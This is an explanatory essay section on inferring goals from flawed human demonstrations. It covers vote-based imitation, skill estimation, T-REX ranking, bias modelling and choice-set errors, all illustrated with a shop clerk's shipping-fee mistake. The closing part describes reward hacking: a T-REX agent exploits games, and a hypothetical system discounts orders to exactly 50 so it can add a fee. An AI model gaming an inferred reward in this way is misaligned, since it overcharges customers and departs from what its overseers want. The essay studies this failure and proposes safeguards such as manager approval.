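The parallel is exact for a learner that has only unlabelled behaviour and no assumption about how it relates to what is correct or wanted. Ammons and colleagues' miner could not solve that version of its problem because the same traces were compatible with any set of correct ones. In the same way, one policy is compatible with any reward function. In both cases the difficulty remains after the learner has seen everything the program or person would ever do. (The parallel doesn't extend to Gold's theorem, which concerns correct examples only.)

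Ammons and colleagues assume that working programs mostly behave correctly, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The noisily rational model makes a more precise version of this assumption about people. Both assumptions let a learner recognize occasional mistakes, but they don't help with the order of 50, for which the system usually charges the wrong fee.

If a tool mines the rule "an order of 50 pays 5", it preserves a bug that the shop already has. Inferring the wrong goal can lead to harm that the person never caused, because a learner may use the inferred reward function to choose actions in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. Whether this happens depends on which wrong goal it infers. A learner that infers "do whatever the clerk does" repeats the clerk's mistakes, but one that infers the reversed goal would get almost every fee wrong.

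People also tend to be less consistent than programs, which can help the learner. A clerk who sometimes forgets the rule will ship other orders of 50 for free, and those orders are evidence of the goal.

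## Which remedies from software carry over to learning from demonstrations?

Most methods for coping with bugs in mined rules have a counterpart in learning from people:

| Remedy in software | Counterpart for demonstrations | Information it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the most common usage | Treat mistakes as random noise | None beyond the behaviour |
| Give better code more weight | Estimate each demonstrator's skill | Who gave which demonstration |
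| Use written requirements and ask questions | Ask people to rank demonstrations | Someone's judgement of the results |
| Allow for common bugs | Model people's biases | How people tend to go wrong |

We can test each remedy on the example of the clerk who charges 5 for shipping on every order of exactly 50, although the shop wants those orders to ship free.

### Outvoting the mistakes

A learner that copies many people can outperform all of them if their mistakes differ. *Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models that were trained only on games by players below a fixed rating and could play better than those players. A model that always picks its most probable move in effect takes a majority vote among the players, which removes errors that only a few of them make.

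In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 experts who wrote about invented people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing got over 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer. When it instead picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it was right about as often as a single expert.

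Voting can find the right answer even when most voters are wrong, if their errors are spread over many different answers. About 20 of the 100 experts answer any given question correctly. If the other 80 are spread evenly over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only two votes. But our clerk has only two fees to choose from, so if most clerks get an order of 50 wrong, they all choose the same wrong fee, and it wins the vote. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people often share misconceptions, and that a majority vote can then fail.

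Programmers share mistakes too, and language models learn from their code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that bugs in generated code often resemble common human ones. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), Guo, Ye and colleagues gave seven models the code leading up to a line that had once contained a bug and asked them to continue it. GPT-4 wrote a correct line in 12% of cases, compared with 30% for ordinary code. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original programmer's.

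The models might have memorised those bugs. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model See, Model Do?*, using 16,899 one-line Java bugs and their fixes. They estimated which versions had been in the models' training data, then had each model complete the code five times. The models reproduced the bug much more often than the fix, even when only the fix had been in the training data. They reproduced the bug most often when only the bug had been in the data. Memorisation therefore explains part of the result, but the surrounding code also seems to lead models to make the same mistake as the programmer.

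Every test used a place where a programmer had made a mistake, so these results don't mean that models usually write bugs. The models in the 2026 study were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, although one model's 15-billion version did no better than its 3-billion version.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues found one sign that the models had learned to favour correct code. They compared the least probable token (a short piece of text) in the buggy and fixed versions of each line, and the fix scored higher in 68% to 79% of pairs, depending on the model and its training data. They conclude that a model can assign the fix a higher probability and still write the bug. But the result depends on the measure. By average token probability, one model favoured the fix in 60% of pairs when its training data contained only the fix, and in 38% when it contained only the bug. The code the models wrote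 is better evidence of what a user would get.

### Finding the skilled demonstrators

Instead of giving everyone an equal vote, a learner can try to work out who is good at the task. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator a skill level ρ between 0 and 1. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, the probability that a demonstrator takes a particular one is

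ρ × (its probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

A demonstrator with a skill of 1 follows the best policy, and one with a skill of 0 acts at random. The learner knows who gave each demonstration but not how skilled they are. It adjusts its estimates of the best policy and each demonstrator's skill together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

This works very well when the unskilled demonstrators actually act at random. In a simulated game with moving obstacles, one demonstrator out of ten played almost perfectly and the other nine played almost randomly. Ordinary copying earned an average reward of 0.18 and the new method earned 0.91, out of a maximum of about 1.

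The gains were smaller with real people. Six people of varying ability used a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven mixtures of their demonstrations, the method succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best alternative. With all the demonstrations combined, both succeeded 78% of the time. The method also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by strength without access to their ratings.

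When people share a mistake, the method can wrongly rate those who avoid it as unskilled. Suppose ten clerks each handle one order of 50. Seven charge 5 for shipping because they read the same misprinted notice, and three correctly ship the order free. The method estimates skill separately for orders of this kind. If it assumes the charge is correct, it can rate the seven as experts and the three as guessing, which gives the data a probability of (1/2)³, or 1/8. If it assumes free shipping is correct, the seven must be guessing, and the probability is (1/2)⁷, or 1/128. The data are therefore 16 times as probable under the misprinted rule as under the correct one.

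The quality weighting used in specification mining is partly protected against this because it includes clues, such as readability, that don't depend on whether code follows the rule in question. Beliaev and colleagues, by contrast, estimate skill from the demonstrations alone.

### Asking which attempt was better

Someone who can't do a task well may still recognise when another person does it better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such judgements in a method called T-REX. Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly perfect. T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. It assumes that the probability of a person ranking demonstration B above demonstration A is

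exp(total reward of B) / (exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B)).

For example, if the totals are 1 for A and 3 for B, this probability is about 88%. T-REX adjusts its reward function to fit the rankings, then trains an agent to maximize that reward.

Brown and colleagues tried this on eight Atari video games. For each game they used 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, ranked by score, and hid the score on the screen from the learner. The T-REX agent beat the best demonstration in seven games. Four of the games show how varied the results were:

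| Game | Best demonstration | Agent that copies | T-REX agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

The rankings don't have to be perfect. When paid workers compared videos of the demonstrations, their combined judgements were right for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

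Ranking demonstrations can help when adding more of them does little. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) compares two learners on 100 small simulated grids, using poor demonstrations. Without rankings, increasing the number of demonstrations from 2 to 30 reduced the average loss only from 3.5 to 3.2. With rankings, the same increase reduced it from 1.8 to 0.006.

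Rankings of demonstrations show a learner what not to do as well as what to do, according to *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). They also rule out the explanation that a person wants nothing in particular, since such a person would have no reason to prefer one demonstration to another. The learner still has to assume that people rank honestly and roughly correctly, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

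In the shop example, a ranking helps only if the demonstrations differ in the shipping fee for an order of 50. If every clerk charges 5, the manager can't compare that fee with free shipping unless the tool shows an invented record in which an order of 50 ships free. Showing that record amounts to asking the manager the question that exposed the bug in the checkout code.

T-REX also doesn't need a person's rankings if the demonstrator improves with practice. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues assumed that an agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones, and T-REX still learned useful reward functions for simulated walking and hopping robots. This assumption would have failed for the Android apps whose updates introduced cryptographic mistakes almost as often as they fixed them. The simulated agent received a reward for moving well, but the apps' developers often had no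 sign that anything was wrong.

### Allowing for a known bias

If psychologists have identified a mistake that people systematically make, a learner can include it in its planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn that a learner which treats systematic mistakes as noise may get a person's preferences wrong. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner could accurately predict this person's smoking without identifying what they value.

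Their planner allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, or extra impatience about delays that start now. In a simple version, a reward of *r* after a delay of *d* steps is worth *r* / (1 + *d*). Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian café at 18 and a doughnut at 10. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, so the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the café 18/6 = 3. She heads for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 18/3 = 6, so she goes in and eats the doughnut.

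Evans and colleagues gave a model with hyperbolic discounting three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts on two of them and took a long detour to the café on the third. The model calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

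That is weak support, since the margin of error was 7 percentage points, enough to include an even split. The person in the drawings was also fictional, so nobody could check the answers against a real preference. The experiment does show that many people don't simply infer a person's preference from that person's most frequent choice.

### Learning the bias from data

Researchers can't list every human bias in advance, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's planner along with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true goal in some tasks.

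They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small mazes. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. Half of them also chose their moves noisily. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, inferred the rewards, and then planned a route using them. The table shows how much of the best possible reward these routes earned on average:

| How the learner models the demonstrator | Share of the best possible reward |
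| --- | --- |
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner and goals together, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner and goals together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The learner with no starting assumption earned almost nothing but predicted behaviour well, a combination that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. It predicted 72% of perfect demonstrators' moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the learner that started by assuming near-perfect planning.

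Learning the planner also had a drawback, because it required a neural network that planned only approximately. With perfect demonstrators, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the best possible reward, compared with 86.9% for a planner learned from known goals. But with demonstrators that planned well and moved noisily, the exact planner earned only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for now, learners should combine data with what researchers already know about human biases.

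Suppose we apply the known-goals method to our clerk. The clerk used to work at another shop, where the written policy was free shipping "from 30", but always charged shipping on orders of exactly 30. The learner can now infer that this clerk reads "from" as "above". But a clerk with that habit charges shipping on an order of exactly 50 whether the current policy is "from 50" or "above 50", so if the two policies were equally likely to begin with, they still are. A perfect model of the mistake removes the learner's false confidence that the shop wants the charge, but the learner still needs to ask what the policy is.

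### Options the person did not have

A learner can also go wrong by misjudging which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never notice the cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

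In the worst case, the learner infers the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose our clerk wants to charge as little as possible on an order of 50, but the till allows only fees of 5 and 10, so the clerk charges 5. If the learner assumes the choices were 0 and 5, it will infer that the clerk prefers higher fees. If it assumes they were 0, 5 and 10, charging 5 is not evidence of a preference for either higher or lower fees.

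Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids where the robot had to avoid lava. In each case, the robot's list of possible routes included the best one, which the person could not take.

| Robot's list of routes | Average loss | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Includes all the person's routes | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Leaves out some of the person's routes | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median loss was zero in both cases, so the high average comes from a few very bad results. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options when in doubt. This reduces the risk of inferring the opposite goal, but it doesn't prevent mistakes like the peanut one, where the robot's list is already too long.

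Software miners face a similar problem when programmers accept a library's default setting without considering the alternatives, as many may have done with ECB encryption.

### Different evidence from programs and people

Several of the most useful methods for software can't be applied to a person. An engineer can run the checkout code on the same order many times and change one comparison between runs, but nobody can replay a clerk's day with one habit removed. A person who repeats a task may have learned something or become tired in the meantime, so the second attempt is not a clean test. A crash also shows that a program has gone wrong, even to someone who doesn't know what the program is for, whereas a clerk who charges the wrong fee moves on to the next order without any such sign.

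A clerk can say, "I thought the notice said above 50." That statement is better evidence than any number of further orders. The learner still has to decide how far to trust it, because people can misremember their reasons or give the answer they think is expected.

The goal may also be less settled than in software. The shop's manager has the authority to decide what the fee should be and can write the decision down with a date, but nobody has that role for Alice. If she says at home that she wants to eat at the café and says at the doughnut shop that she wants a doughnut, neither answer has to be a mistake. Evans and colleagues treat the preference without the discounting as the real one. That is a reasonable choice for the smoker who wishes to quit, but observation alone can't show that it is correct.

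People can also change their minds. If Alice stops caring about vegetarian food, her old trips to the café still correctly reflect what she wanted then. A learner that combines them with her new trips may classify one set as mistakes.

### Copying a mistake and pursuing it

Imitation learning aims to replicate an expert's behaviour, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), so a system that copies our clerk perfectly repeats the clerk's mistake but doesn't extend it. Real copies are imperfect and add their own errors. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the copying agent scored below the average demonstration in all eight games.

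A system that optimises an inferred goal can do much better or much worse than the person it learned from. In Q\*bert, the T-REX agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which happened in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, it learned to prolong games without a clear winner. It lost by less than the demonstrations did, but long games are not the aim of Pong. In Hero, it scored nothing, although one demonstration had scored 13,235. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they had the true scores, which a system inferring what a person wants does not have.

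Suppose 2% of the shop's orders come to exactly 50 and another 8% come to between 51 and 54. A system that copies the clerk overcharges the 2%. A second system, which can also offer discounts, infers that the shop values each fee it collects on an order of 50. It discounts an order of 52 to 50, then charges 5 for shipping, so the customer pays 55 instead of 52. It does this wherever it can and so overcharges 10% of customers, five times as many as the clerk did.

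Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully, combining demonstrations with other sources of information, and considering optimisation methods that allow for errors in the reward function. In the shop, one such precaution would be to require the manager's approval for anything no clerk has done before. When the system first proposed discounting an order from 52 to 50, the manager would then ask why it was bringing the total to exactly 50.
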